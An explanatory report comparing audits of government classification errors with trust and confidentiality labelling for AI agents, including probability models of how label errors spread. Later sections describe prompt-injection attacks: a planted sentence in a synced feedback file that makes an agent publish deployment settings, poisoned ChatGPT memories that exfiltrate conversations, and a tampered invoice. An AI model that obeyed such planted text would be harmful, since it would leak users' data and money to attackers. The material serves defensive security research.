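Executive Order 13526 requires agencies to inspect themselves and review representative samples of their original and derivative classification decisions. The CIA's *Agency Annual Self-Inspection Program Data* (2015), a form sent to ISOO, describes one such inspection. Full-time classification specialists gathered documents from the agency's five main areas of business around Washington, and teams of three visited 16 field locations. They also interviewed staff, after promising that the visits would not lead to punishment. The reviewers had the classification guides and could ask officers about their work, which few outsiders can do. But they worked for the agency they were assessing, and in the field the officers under review helped them select documents.

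ISOO also sends its own inspectors to agencies, where they read documents, guides and training materials and interview employees. ISOO now aims to read about 1 percent of the derivatively classified documents an agency reports, plus three to five originally classified ones. Its inspectors can compare agencies, but they may know less than a document's author about the harm its disclosure could do.

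Two other kinds of auditor look at how an agency runs its whole classification programme. Inspectors general audit agencies from the inside, and the law protects their independence. The Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010 required inspectors general at agencies with original classification authority to carry out two evaluations, one by September 2013 and another by September 2016. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and can examine several parts of a department at once.

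Readers can also start a review by challenging a marking. If the agency rejects the challenge, the reader can appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose members come from the State, Defense and Justice Departments, the National Archives, and the offices of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. In fiscal 2024 the panel decided one such challenge, from an employee or other authorized holder at the National Security Agency. It upheld the agency's decision but told it exactly how to mark the portions.

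People without access can request a mandatory declassification review, in which an agency decides whether it can release particular records. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to ISCAP. The panel can read the whole document, but the requester has to argue for releasing passages without seeing them.

### Marking errors and wrong decisions

A marking error is a fault in the information that should accompany a classification, such as a missing source or date. A wrong classification decision assigns the wrong level or restricts information that needs no protection. Either error can occur without the other, as when a war plan is correctly classified as Secret but lacks a declassification date, or a canteen menu carries every required mark but should not be classified.

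ISOO's *1988 Report to the President* (1989) contains the largest published count that separates the two. Over three fiscal years, pairs of ISOO analysts read 17,093 documents and recorded 7,196 discrepancies. One document could have several.

| Discrepancy | Type | Number | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing portion marks | Marking | 2,077 | 12.2% |
| Other missing or improper markings | Marking | 1,178 | 6.9% |
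| Missing or improper declassification instructions | Marking | 1,030 | 6.0% |
| Indefinite secrecy where a date or event seemed possible | Decision on duration | 676 | 4.0% |
| "Multiple sources" cited but not listed | Marking | 575 | 3.4% |
| Derivative decision marked as original | Marking | 549 | 3.2% |
| Questionable overclassification | Decision | 380 | 2.2% |
| Some portions needlessly classified | Decision | 320 | 1.9% |
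| Clear-cut overclassification | Decision | 279 | 1.6% |
| Level too high | Decision | 121 | 0.7% |
| Level too low | Decision | 6 | 0.04% |
| Classifier apparently lacked authority | Authority | 5 | 0.03% |

The four kinds of overclassification add up to 1,100 cases. Some documents may have had more than one kind, so no more than 6.4 percent of the sample was affected. That figure includes the questionable cases, in which the analysts thought secrecy was unnecessary but could see an argument for it.

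Marking errors were more common, and ISOO regarded many of them as minor technical faults. Some can still cause wrong decisions later, because people who use a document as a source rely on its portion marks and list of sources. If it has no declassification instructions, they leave them out of their own documents too.

ISOO sampled only classified documents, so its analysts could notice a Confidential cable that should have been Secret, but not a secret in an unclassified email. The six documents they found with too low a level therefore do not show that permissive errors are rare. All the document reviews described here have this limitation. To find secrets that nobody had marked, auditors would have to search unclassified files as well.

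### The Gulf War documents

In 1991, ISOO read 10,533 documents, including 2,115 about the Gulf War. ISOO's *1991 Report to the President* (1992) gives an error rate of 8 percent for the war documents and 33 percent for the rest. Analysts found only one clear-cut case of overclassification among the war documents. They found no overclassification of any kind in the 1,461 from US Central Command, which ran the war, and US Special Operations Command.

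ISOO concluded that the results challenged a common belief that officials overclassify more as tension rises. That conclusion is reasonable, since these officials were working under pressure and had good reason to be overcautious. But documents about planning and fighting a war are also more likely to need secrecy than ordinary office memos, so there may have been fewer opportunities to overclassify. The classification guidance that Central Command issued early in the deployment may also have helped.

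The overall error rate was also low because many of the war documents were cables. The rules did not require electronic messages to state the basis for their classification, so ISOO did not count its omission as an error. Cables made up two-thirds of the war documents, compared with 45 percent of the other documents ISOO read that year.

### What GAO found at the Defense Department

GAO's *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006) reported much higher figures 15 years later. Auditors read 111 recently classified documents from five offices within the Office of the Secretary of Defense and found 213 marking errors. At least one error appeared in 93 of the documents, or 84 percent. In 42 percent, the writer left out required details of the sources, and 25 percent had improper declassification instructions.

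The auditors also questioned the classification decisions in 29 documents, or 26 percent. Most often they doubted that everything marked as classified met the criteria. In other cases they found similar information treated inconsistently within a document, or a stated reason for secrecy that didn't seem to match the contents.

GAO then asked the offices to respond. Three replied about 17 of the 29 documents, and the other two did not respond about the remaining 12. In 13 of the 17, GAO had questioned whether all the information marked Confidential or Secret needed classification. Of those 13, the three offices agreed that the information in five was unclassified and that a sixth should drop from Secret to Confidential. They gave no opinion on three.

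The offices therefore conceded overclassification in at least six of the 111 documents, about 5 percent. The true number could be higher, because some offices never answered and those that did were judging their own work. But the auditors may also have questioned some decisions because they didn't know enough about the subject. The 26 percent figure includes all the decisions the auditors questioned, and the offices agreed that only some of those were mistakes.

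GAO could not draw a random sample because nobody knew how many classified documents the department held, so it warned against applying the percentages to the whole department.

The report also examined self-inspection in 19 parts of the department. Only eight carried out the required inspections, and only seven regularly reviewed documents as part of them. Ten relied on less rigorous "staff assistance visits", in which visitors explained how to meet the requirements and briefed local commanders informally on any problems. These visits produced no official report for tracking whether the problems were fixed.

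### What the CIA found in its own files

The CIA reviewed 2,614 documents in fiscal 2015. It concluded that its staff tended to choose the right level for the right reasons but were bad at portion marking. It reported that 5.02 percent of a sample of "over 2,100 documents" were overclassified and 3.03 percent were underclassified. On the same form, it separately counted 126 documents that did not meet the standards for classification and 73 with the wrong level. The CIA did not explain on the form how the two sets of figures relate.

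Reviewers judged that 17.31 percent of Top Secret documents were classified too high, and that nearly all of those should have been Secret. The rate was 2.84 percent for Secret documents and below 1 percent for Confidential ones. An agency-wide average therefore hides a much higher error rate among the most restricted documents.

CIA staff generally marked portions correctly in finished intelligence reports and other documents meant for readers outside the agency, but they usually left portion marks out of emails, internal cables and spreadsheets. To fix this, the agency considered changing its software for preparing cables.

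The CIA did not necessarily correct these errors when it found them. Its reviewers often could not easily edit the documents they had examined, so they told officers or local classification specialists about recurring mistakes, hoping to prevent more.

### Withdrawn and disputed records

ISOO's highest published rate of wrong decisions comes from records that agencies had already singled out. Beginning in 1995, agencies searched the open shelves of the National Archives for documents they thought the government had released without proper review. ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) identified ten unrelated efforts of this kind. According to a History News Network account of the audit, these efforts had removed at least 25,315 publicly available records. After the withdrawals became public in 2006, the head of the National Archives, Allen Weinstein, suspended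 them until ISOO finished its audit.

The National Archives (2006) announced that the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) would audit a statistically significant sample of the records withdrawn from public access. ISOO found that 24 percent of the sampled records clearly should not have been withdrawn for classification reasons and that another 12 percent were questionable. J. William Leonard, then ISOO's director, noted that the people making these decisions were clearly right only 64 percent of the time, even though they had training and the latest guides.

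Some of the bad withdrawals were deliberate. Leonard explained that officials had removed documents they did not consider secret in order to hide which others were sensitive. As a result, later reviewers, including members of the audit team, could not tell which records contained secrets. Better training would not have prevented those withdrawals, because the officials had not misunderstood the rules.

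The Federation of American Scientists' *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant* (2006) treated the audit as representative of classification throughout the government. Leonard also thought the problems it found reflected wider ones. The audit is good evidence that trained people with written guidance can make many mistakes, but its percentages apply only to the withdrawals. The records were historical, and many had been open to the public before someone searched them for secrets. In 1988, ISOO had noted that recent documents differ greatly in sensitivity from those that have remained classified in inactive files for years.

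Appealed documents are an even more selected group. ISCAP released more information from 65 percent of the documents it reviewed between 1996 and 2010. ISOO reports that ISCAP decided appeals covering 33 documents in fiscal 2024. It released 20 in full and six in part, and upheld the agency's decision on the other seven, so requesters got new information from 79 percent.

These rates show that agencies often defend secrecy that a panel drawn from several departments considers unnecessary. They don't measure the share of all classified documents that are wrongly classified, because requesters choose records they think the government can release, and those records reach the panel only after an agency has refused them twice. The panel also decides whether information still needs protection, which can change with time. In 2024, it released all the documents in an appeal about American involvement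 in Laos in 1961, but their contents may well have needed protection in 1961.

### Why the rates differ

Even the phrase "error rate" has more than one meaning. ISOO's reports from this period divide the number of discrepancies by the number of documents, so a document with three faults counts three times. GAO's 84 percent is the share of documents with at least one marking error. Applying ISOO's formula to each review gives a fairer comparison:

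| Review | Documents | Faults per 100 documents | Overclassification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISOO, fiscal 1986–88 | 17,093 | 42 | up to 6.4%, including questionable cases |
| ISOO, Gulf War documents, 1991 | 2,115 | 8 | one clear-cut case |
| GAO, 2006 | 111 | 192 (marking errors only) | 26% questioned, at least 5% conceded |
| CIA, 2015 | 2,614 | 180 | 5% |

The number of faults depends heavily on what the reviewers looked for. The CIA's total includes 943 documents that were classified at the correct level and cited a suitable guide but omitted others that also applied. ISOO had no such category in the 1980s. Missing portion marks account for nearly half of the CIA's total.

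Estimates of overclassification are closer together, at about 5 or 6 percent, apart from the Gulf War documents and GAO's unresolved questions. Part of that agreement is probably luck, because ISOO included doubtful cases, GAO's figure is a minimum, and the CIA was judging itself. None of the three used a random sample of the government's classified documents. ISOO doubted that anyone could construct a fully representative sample, and most of the documents it read in the 1980s came from headquarters rather than field offices.

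In 2004 a senior Defense Department official gave Congress a far higher estimate, that perhaps 50 percent of information was overclassified, according to GAO. The estimate included information that deserved protection at a lower level. ISOO, by contrast, had concluded in 1988 that the evidence was strong enough to reject claims that the system was severely flawed.

Auditors and critics can judge the same page by different standards, so their views conflict less than they seem to. An auditor usually checks whether a document meets the official criteria and may record no error if an employee correctly followed an overcautious guide, whereas a critic may object to the guide itself. Low error rates in these reviews are therefore better evidence that staff follow the rules than that the rules restrict only what they need to.

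### Whether errors fell after the audits

ISOO hoped that its document reviews would make classifiers more careful by reminding them that someone might question their decisions. Its early figures show some signs of improvement. Clear-cut overclassification fell from about 2 percent of the documents ISOO read in fiscal 1986 and 1987 to 1.2 percent in fiscal 1988, but the share without required portion marks rose from about 11 to 13 percent over the same period. The overall error rate was 42 percent for fiscal 1986 to 1989, then 33 percent in 1991 for documents unrelated to the Gulf War.

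That decline is weak evidence that the audits reduced errors. ISOO reviewed a different mix of agencies and document types each year, and a few agencies accounted for a disproportionate share of the errors, so adding or dropping one of them could change the average even if nobody's work had improved. A fair test would have followed the same offices over time and compared them with similar offices that ISOO had not visited.

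ISOO noticed in 1991 that agencies whose senior officials openly supported the classification programme and enforced its rules made the fewest errors. Those officials may have caused the better marking, or they may have run better offices in general. After the 2006 audit, Leonard asked agency heads to sample current documents routinely and to consider appointing impartial officials whose only job would be to look for improper classification. The Defense Department agreed with all six recommendations GAO made to it that year.

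Later reviews found some of the same faults. The CIA noted in 2015 that missing portion marks were its greatest weakness, as in previous years. In fiscal 2024, ISOO found errors or discrepancies in 34 percent of the documents it read at five agencies. The most common fault was citing "multiple sources" without listing them, a fault its analysts had also counted in the 1980s.

The 34 percent from 2024 is the share of documents with at least one fault, while ISOO's 33 percent from 1991 counted every fault separately. Counted the 1991 way, the 2024 figure would be at least 34 faults per 100 documents and probably more. The comparison shows no sign of progress over three decades, but it isn't firm evidence of decline either, because the 2024 figure comes from only 161 documents, and four of the five agencies mainly used secrets that other agencies had produced.

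### How much the system can still check

ISOO now reviews far fewer documents than it used to. In fiscal 1988, with 13 staff and a budget of $918,000, it reviewed 8,511. In fiscal 2024 it reviewed 161, less than 2 percent as many, partly because inspectors struggled to find suitable documents at agencies that create few of their own. Still, people outside the agencies check only a very small share of classified material. Agencies reported nearly 50 million derivative decisions for 2017.

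Agencies have most of the capacity for checking, and reported the equivalent of 649 full-time employees working on self-inspection in fiscal 2024. ISOO's annual report does not combine their findings into a government-wide error rate. ISOO has begun choosing which agencies to inspect based on risk factors such as security incidents, training records and past results. This should direct its limited inspectors to where they are most needed, but future error rates will come from agencies chosen partly because they looked weak, so those rates will be a poor guide to other agencies.

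ISCAP decided 14 declassification appeals in fiscal 2024, and staff closed another 44 because they were invalid or the requester had withdrawn them. With 34 new appeals arriving, the backlog of about 1,200 shrank by roughly 24, and at that pace it would take about 50 years to clear.

ISOO told the president in August 2025 that the classification system could not be reformed without investment in people, processes and technology. It said the system had largely stayed the same for more than seventy years, with much of its information still on paper. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (2026) proposes that Congress require agencies to publish yearly audits using standard measures, and reward employees who successfully challenge a classification.

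Officials also hope software can do some of the work. The State Department began using AI in 2022 to help decide which old diplomatic cables it could release, because there were too many for people to read. By June 2024 it had reviewed 450,000 cables this way. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *PIDB CY2025 Report to Congress* (2026) lists AI-assisted declassification among the advisory board's main concerns for 2025. These projects mainly review old records, long after other people have relied on the original labels.

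For new documents, ISOO recommends marking tools that supply standard markings and sources as someone writes an email. These tools could prevent many of the omissions that auditors keep finding, but they would do less to stop writers from choosing the wrong classification level.

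## How a wrong label spreads through an agent

When an agent combines text from several sources, its software also combines their labels, including any wrong ones. A single restrictive error (trusted text marked "untrusted") makes the whole context untrusted, so the chance of a false "untrusted" label rises with every source the agent reads. A permissive error (untrusted text marked "trusted") has no effect while the context also contains something correctly marked "untrusted". Otherwise, the mislabeled text passes as trusted. Memory and delegation can then carry the mistake into later work, much as derivative classification carries a wrong marking from one government document to the next.

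### What the join does to each kind of error

A small probability model shows how fast the errors build up. Its rates are assumptions chosen for illustration, and real agents may have very different ones. Suppose an agent reads n sources, each independent of the others, and let

- u = 0.1 be the chance that a source is untrusted,
- α = 0.02 be the chance that a trusted source gets the label "untrusted" (a restrictive error), and
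- β = 0.05 be the chance that an untrusted source gets the label "trusted" (a permissive error).

Take a context in which every source deserves trust. The join gives the right answer only if all n labels are right, which happens with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The chance of a false "untrusted" is therefore

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

which is 2% for one source and 33% for 20. To keep it below 5% with 20 sources, the labeller would have to get α down to about one error in 390.

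Permissive errors need one more step, because the software sees only the label. What matters to a defender is how often a context marked "trusted" contains something untrusted. A single source can earn the label "trusted" in two ways. It may deserve trust and have the right label, with probability (1 − u)(1 − α) = 0.882, or it may be untrusted and have the wrong one, with probability uβ = 0.005. So a source marked "trusted" deserves the label with probability

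r = (1 − u)(1 − α) / [(1 − u)(1 − α) + uβ] = 0.882 / 0.887 ≈ 0.994

A context marked "trusted" consists entirely of such sources, so the chance that at least one of them is untrusted is 1 − rⁿ.

| Sources read | All-trusted contexts marked "untrusted" | Contexts marked "trusted" that hold an untrusted source | The same cases as a share of all contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
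| 5 | 9.6% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 5.5% | 1.7% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 10.7% | 1.0% |
| 50 | 63.6% | 24.6% | 0.06% |

The last column rises and then falls because the join masks many permissive errors. About 88% of contexts with 20 sources contain at least one untrusted source, and one correct "untrusted" label makes the whole context untrusted. Only about 9% of these contexts are marked "trusted". Long contexts are therefore rarely mislabelled as trusted, but a "trusted" label is less reliable on a long context than on a short one.

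Labels can be joined inside a single tool result, before the agent has combined anything. According to GitHub's labelling documentation on pkg.go.dev, a search across several repositories returns one label for the whole result, because the items arrive in one block and the agent could copy any of them anywhere. If the software wrongly marks one public repository as private, every item in the result is labelled private.

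*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a permission system for agents and proves that its labels either stay the same or become more restrictive as the agent reads. If an action fails because the context isn't trusted enough, further reading won't unblock it. If the first file in a session is wrongly labelled "untrusted", the error therefore lasts for the rest of the session unless someone deliberately relaxes the label.

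### Missing and extra readers

Joining several reader lists keeps only the people who appear on all of them, so someone entitled to read all n sources is lost if even one list omits them. If each list omits an entitled reader with probability α, the chance of losing that person is again 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ, or 33% for 20 sources at the assumed rate. Someone wrongly included on one list stays in the result only if every other list includes them too. If each of the others does so with probability q, the chance of this is qⁿ⁻¹, which is less than 1% for five sources and q = 0.3.

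But q can be much higher than that. In Microsoft's mailbox example, Priya has sent Alex a sales preview that Marco may not see yet, and Marco has written to Alex as well. Suppose the software wrongly adds Marco to the readers of Priya's message. Then

{Alex, Priya, Marco} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex, Marco}

and the agent may send Marco the figures. If the agent had also read a message between Alex and Dana, the intersection would have shrunk to {Alex} and the error would have done no harm. Extra readers are most dangerous when the agent is answering the very person who shouldn't be on the list, because that person's own messages naturally include them. They are also dangerous within a team whose members share most of their documents. With q = 0.95 and five sources, the wrong reader survives 81% of the time.

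No other message, however, can restore a reader who is missing from a label. If Priya sent her message to Marco through a mailing list and the software failed to look up the list's members, Marco would be left off the label permanently.

### Errors that repeat and errors that attackers look for

The model assumes that each source is labelled independently. In practice, many labels come from the tool that fetched the data or from a general rule, so one decision covers many pieces of text. If an agent fetches 20 trusted emails with a mail tool that has a single label, there is only one chance to get the label wrong, so the risk of a false "untrusted" is 2% rather than 33%. But if that label is wrong, it is wrong on every call, in every session, for everyone who uses the tool. The n in the formulas should therefore count separate labelling decisions rather than pieces of text.

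Attackers break the assumption in another way, because they choose where to put their text. Imagine an agent with 50 tools that all return text outsiders can write, and suppose each has a 1% chance of being wrongly marked "trusted". An attacker who picked a tool at random would meet a wrong label 1% of the time. But the chance that at least one of the 50 is wrong is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

and an attacker who searches for the weakest entry needs only one. With 100 such tools, the figure is 63%. These rates are assumptions too, but they show why a low average error rate can be misleading. A company could correctly report that 99% of its tool labels were right and still have an opening.

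Once an attacker has found the opening, the agent still has to call that tool during a task in which nothing else makes the context untrusted, and the model has to follow the planted instruction. The attacker can improve the odds by planting text in many places and waiting. Finding such an opening may not be hard, since GitHub publishes its labelling code and anyone can search it for cases that the rules don't fit.

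### From a synced file to a public post

GitHub's rules mark files in private repositories as trusted because only collaborators can change them, but a collaborator can add text that someone else wrote.

Suppose a company collects customer feedback through a form on its website. Every night, an automated job copies new entries into a file in a private repository, where developers can search them. The job runs under a collaborator's account, so the file gets the label (trusted, private). It should be (untrusted, private), because anyone can fill in the form. An attacker submits a complaint about the software, followed by a sentence telling coding assistants to include the deployment settings in the next public release note.

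A developer then asks an agent to draft a release note that addresses recent feedback. The agent reads the file and the deployment settings, both marked (trusted, private), so their join has the same label. The policy in the earlier GitHub example bars public posting only from an (untrusted, private) context, so if the model follows the attacker's sentence, the software lets it publish the settings. The sync job had permission to write the file, and the labelling code, the join and the policy engine all worked as designed.

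If the agent had also read one public issue during the task, its context would have become untrusted and the policy would have blocked the post. The company would have been safe by luck, and the file's wrong label would have stayed hidden until the agent did a task without reading a public issue.

### Into memory, sub-agents and later sessions

Many agents save notes for later use. After reading the feedback, the agent in this example might save a note that customers want release notes to list the deployment settings. The note contains none of the attacker's exact words, and the software derives its label, (trusted, private), from the context.

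*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes this kind of laundering in memory systems where each author signs its entries cryptographically, so that nobody can forge one. When an agent summarises outside text, it signs the summary as its own work. The signature correctly identifies who wrote the summary but doesn't show where its ideas came from.

Outside text has entered a real product's memory in a similar way. ChatGPT's Mac app had a feature called Memories, which stored what the app had learned about the user. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes how a malicious document or website could plant instructions there. The app would then send all of the user's later conversations to the attacker's server by loading an invisible image whose web address contained their text. The attacker had to reach the user only once, because the app treated the planted memory as a record of the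 user's own preferences.

A memory note can also draw on many sources. If the agent built a note from 15 sources, all marked "trusted", then under the model above there is an 8% chance that at least one of them was untrusted, compared with 0.6% for a single source. An agent that reads one short note can therefore inherit the labelling risk of a long session that ended weeks ago. Restrictive errors accumulate in the same way, because a note saved from a context wrongly labelled untrusted makes every later session that reads it untrusted too.

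Agents also hand work to sub-agents, separate model sessions that each do part of a task. Some designs use them to contain restrictive labels. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a sub-agent can read untrusted pages and return its message in a labelled package, so the main agent's label doesn't change. APPA creates a temporary branch of the agent that starts with the parent's label and takes on any new restrictions in the parent's place. The branch can return an answer only in a fixed form, such as a choice from a short list. Kravchenko and colleagues warn that a hijacked branch can still choose a false answer from the list.

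These designs would not stop the attack through the feedback file, because they isolate only data with a restrictive label and the file doesn't have one. A sub-agent that reads the file keeps its own trusted label, and whatever it sends back is also treated as trusted.

False restrictive labels can also spread through a team of agents. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams of agents that pass work to one another, without using any language models. Each agent kept the most restrictive label it had received, even if it had only relayed the message carrying that label. In one experiment, they marked a single tool call in each task as sensitive and varied the length of the task from 4 to 20 calls, shared among five agents. They compared each team with an ideal network, in which every agent sent its results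 directly, and only, to the agents that needed them. The longer the task, the more calls carried the sensitive label unnecessarily.

The way the agents were connected affected how many calls carried the label. When four of a task's 20 calls were sensitive, the share of labelled calls was about 5 percentage points higher than in the ideal network if every message went through a central coordinator, and about 3 points higher if the agents formed a ring. A team in which every agent could contact every other did as well as the ideal network, but the number of connections to monitor grows with the square of the team's size. Giving all the sensitive tools to a few agents also helped. The labels in the simulation were correct, but a false one would spread by the same routes. A coordinator that picked up a false "untrusted" label would pass it on with everything it relayed afterwards.

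### Why correcting the source leaves its copies wrong

Suppose the company discovers its mistake and marks the feedback file as untrusted. Any session that reads the file after that gets the right label. The note in the agent's memory keeps its wrong label, because the software calculated that label from the file's label at the time the agent saved the note. If the agent read the file in ten sessions and saved two notes in each, 20 notes still carry the wrong label. A later session can act on any of them without opening the file.

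*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a 2026 survey of the risks in AI-assisted programming, reports that existing defences usually check memory entries when an agent writes them but don't reassess them later. Tamper-evident storage doesn't solve this, because it can reveal that someone altered an entry but not that the entry was harmful from the start.

Deleting the source has the same limits as relabelling it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, notes that a fact the user wants forgotten may also exist in logs, summaries, search indexes, saved prompts, shared memories and the agent's learned procedures. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that these leftovers can bring the contamination back after an apparently successful clean-up. Software could in principle trace all the copies if it had a record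 of where each one came from, but it can't do this once a system has merged many entries into a summary without keeping that record. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) concludes that copies, summaries and derived rules each need a separate check. An audit therefore has to trace and relabel them, because correcting the source doesn't do so automatically.

Even a correction that reaches the stored entry may have no effect. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five memory systems that keep outdated facts but mark them as invalid. They loaded each system with a revoked policy and its replacement, then watched what agents did in nine scenarios with nine models. By default, none of the systems enforced the mark. They returned the revoked policy and ranked it above the new one, and agents acted on it. The marks recorded whether a fact was still valid, not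 whether its source deserved trust, but a trust label would fail the same way if the retrieval software didn't check it.

The note about release notes would be especially hard to clean up because it mixes a planted instruction with a true fact about what customers wrote. *memorywire* (2026) proposes a common format for agents' memory operations, with tools for repairing a poisoned store. It reports that the most effective of these was a record of where each entry came from. But when an instruction sat inside an otherwise legitimate memory from a trusted source, no automatic method could remove it without destroying the memory too. The format's recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review.

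### Labels that were wrong from the start and labels lost on the way

The feedback file had the wrong label from the beginning. A correct label can also disappear later, for example when an agent saves a summary in a memory store that can't hold labels. In both cases the attacker's text ends up looking harmless. Better software can preserve a label, but choosing the right one requires knowing who can write to the source.

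*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of failure. Its system, NeuroTaint, examines an agent's log afterwards and tries to determine whether outside text influenced a consequential action. It builds a graph of what the agent read, saved and retrieved, and stores a record of origin with each memory entry so that the record survives into later sessions. For each consequential action, NeuroTaint searches for traces of the outside text, first as exact matches, then as similar wording or meaning. If it finds none, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have done the same thing had the outside text been replaced with something neutral.

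The researchers built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, outside text influenced the action. The other half included cases in which the agent read outside text and took a consequential action, but the text did not influence the action. NeuroTaint found 187 of the 200 real influences and raised 16 false alarms. A baseline modelled on FIDES, which checks whether a path leads from a labelled source to a restricted action, found 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

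| How the outside text reached the action | Scenarios | Found by the FIDES baseline | Found by NeuroTaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent copied its wording | 30 | 29 | 30 |
| The agent reworded it over several steps | 42 | 31 | 35 |
| It changed what the agent did without appearing in the action | 40 | 17 | 37 |
| It crossed into another session or another agent | 30 | 5 | 28 |
| It came from a source with no label or one treated as trusted | 10 | 1 | 10 |

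Labels can get lost in scenarios that cross sessions or agents. The baseline kept its labels only while the program was running. In one scenario, an agent stored a confidential forecast and used it in a report three days later. By then the baseline had no record of where the forecast came from. NeuroTaint had saved that record with the stored forecast, so it could trace the report back to the forecast's source.

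The ten scenarios in the last row are the closest to the feedback file. The baseline missed nine of them, as expected of a system that trusts the labels it is given. NeuroTaint caught all ten, but it also relies on a policy file that lists which tools count as outside sources, so it too could miss a tool left off that list. Ten scenarios are also too few to give a reliable rate.

The comparison probably exaggerates the weakness of FIDES itself. The baseline raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. That looks more like a failure to recognise those frameworks' tools than a limit of labelling. FIDES also marks the agent's whole context as untrusted once it has read untrusted text, so it should restrict an action that the text influenced indirectly, as long as the label isn't lost. NeuroTaint works only after the fact, so it can explain a leak but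 can't prevent one.

MemLineage is designed to preserve labels while the agent is running. For each new memory entry, it records which earlier entries the agent drew on and estimates how strongly each one influenced the result. If a chain of strong links leads back to an outside source, the new entry counts as untrusted and cannot be used to justify a sensitive action. Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of memory attack, using scripted attacks and no live model. MemLineage stopped all three, while signatures alone stopped one.

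Its weak point is the estimate of influence, which can shrink as agents summarise summaries. Ouyang and Hou describe a hypothetical chain in which the first link scores 0.9 and each later link scores 30% less than the one before, which leaves the fifth at about 0.22. A system that ignored links below 0.30 would catch the first summary but miss the fifth, so they recommend a threshold of 0.10 for chains of that length. A lower threshold also marks more harmless notes as untrusted.

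### How SPA carries labels from one request to the next

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) presents a system for agents with persistent memory. The system treats every input as having affected the result, rather than estimating influence, so a label can't fade.

Suppose a user asks an agent on Monday to find an invoice from a supplier called Acme and save the details. An attacker has changed the bank account on the invoice. On Tuesday, the user asks the agent to pay it. The attacker doesn't need to plant an instruction, because the agent can do exactly what the user asked and still pay the wrong person.

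SPA stores Monday's result as the invoice details, their label, and a short description of what they are. On Tuesday, the planning model sees only the description. It writes a complete plan that retrieves the invoice and makes the payment. Before anything runs, a checker works out the label of every value in the plan. The retrieval step restores Monday's label, "untrusted". If the payment tool accepts only trusted details, the checker rejects the plan. The checker also covers decisions, so if the agent pays only when an untrusted document meets some condition, the payment counts as untrusted too.

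To test SPA, Girrens and Wang split each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks into two to five successive requests, so that later ones depended on earlier results. With the label checks on, later plans retrieved a stored result about 90% of the time when one was available, so the agent could reuse its earlier work without showing it to the planner. But with no attack under way, turning the checks on cut the share of tasks the agent completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, mainly because many ordinary tasks use outside information in a consequential action.

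Attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time with the checks on and 0.3% with them off. Keeping outside text away from the planner had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the experiment gives little evidence of how much protection the stored labels add. Girrens and Wang acknowledge that the attack they used mostly targets fresh tool results and is a weak test of delayed attacks through memory.

SPA would preserve a wrong label just as reliably. If the tool that fetched the invoice on Monday had marked it "trusted", Tuesday's retrieval would restore that label, the checker would approve the plan, and the money would go to the attacker. Girrens and Wang assume the security policies are correct. They note that a wrong policy can let unsafe actions through, and leave measuring how well the system handles such mistakes to future work.

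## Label creep and the ways of removing labels

Labels can become too restrictive without anyone making a mistake, because joins keep adding restrictions over a long session. Users of a military computer system encountered this problem, called label creep, in the 1960s, and it now stops AI agents from finishing many ordinary tasks. Designers have found several ways to remove surplus labels or keep them from spreading, but each can also drop a label that the system needed, which turns a restrictive error into a permissive one.

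### The high-water mark in ADEPT-50

The System Development Corporation in California built ADEPT-50 so that several people with different clearances could share one IBM computer. Weissman, in *Security controls in the ADEPT-50 time-sharing system*, a 1969 conference paper, described how it labelled new files automatically. For each job, meaning one user's session, the system kept a record of the highest classification A and the full set of categories C among the files opened so far. When the job opened its next file f, the system updated both:

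A(e) = max(A(e − 1), A(f))

C(e) = C(e − 1) ∪ C(f)

Here e counts the files opened. Any new file received the current values of A and C. If a user opened a Secret file in the category CRYPTO, closed it and then typed a lunch list, the list became Secret and CRYPTO too. Weissman called this the high-water mark, after the ring that water leaves around a bathtub.

The rule settled an argument between the people who ran computers, who feared that automatic labelling would produce too many overclassified files, and security officers, who feared too many underclassified ones. Weissman wrote that the high-water mark rarely underclassified files but tended to overclassify those created late in a job. This follows from the equations, since neither record can go down. The only limit on how high they could rise was the job's clearance, which was the lower of the user's clearance and the terminal's.

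Schaefer recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, a memoir of early computer security, that the system's users found the rule confusing and frustrating. Schaefer had worked on the system's formal model and commuted to the Pentagon during the Vietnam War to help them. Their worst problem was that they would create or change a file, close it, and then be unable to open it again. Weissman's rules suggest one way this could happen. If a file's label rose to Top Secret at one terminal, even the person who had written the file could not open it from a Secret terminal.

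New files also became inaccessible to colleagues. Schaefer remembers the system limiting each one to people who could open every file used in the session, which soon left only one person. Weissman's paper describes a simpler rule that made every new file private to its creator at first. Under either rule, users had to take an extra step before anyone else could read work that nobody had meant to restrict.

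### From files to programs and models

In *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, Denning (1976) generalized such rules using the lattice and the join. The join is the most lenient label that is still safe. *Examples of Lattices*, an explanatory paper on a US Defense Department website, points out that any label at least as high as those of all the inputs would protect them, and that choosing the lowest such label limits overclassification. Labels still creep because using the join means assuming that every input affected the result.

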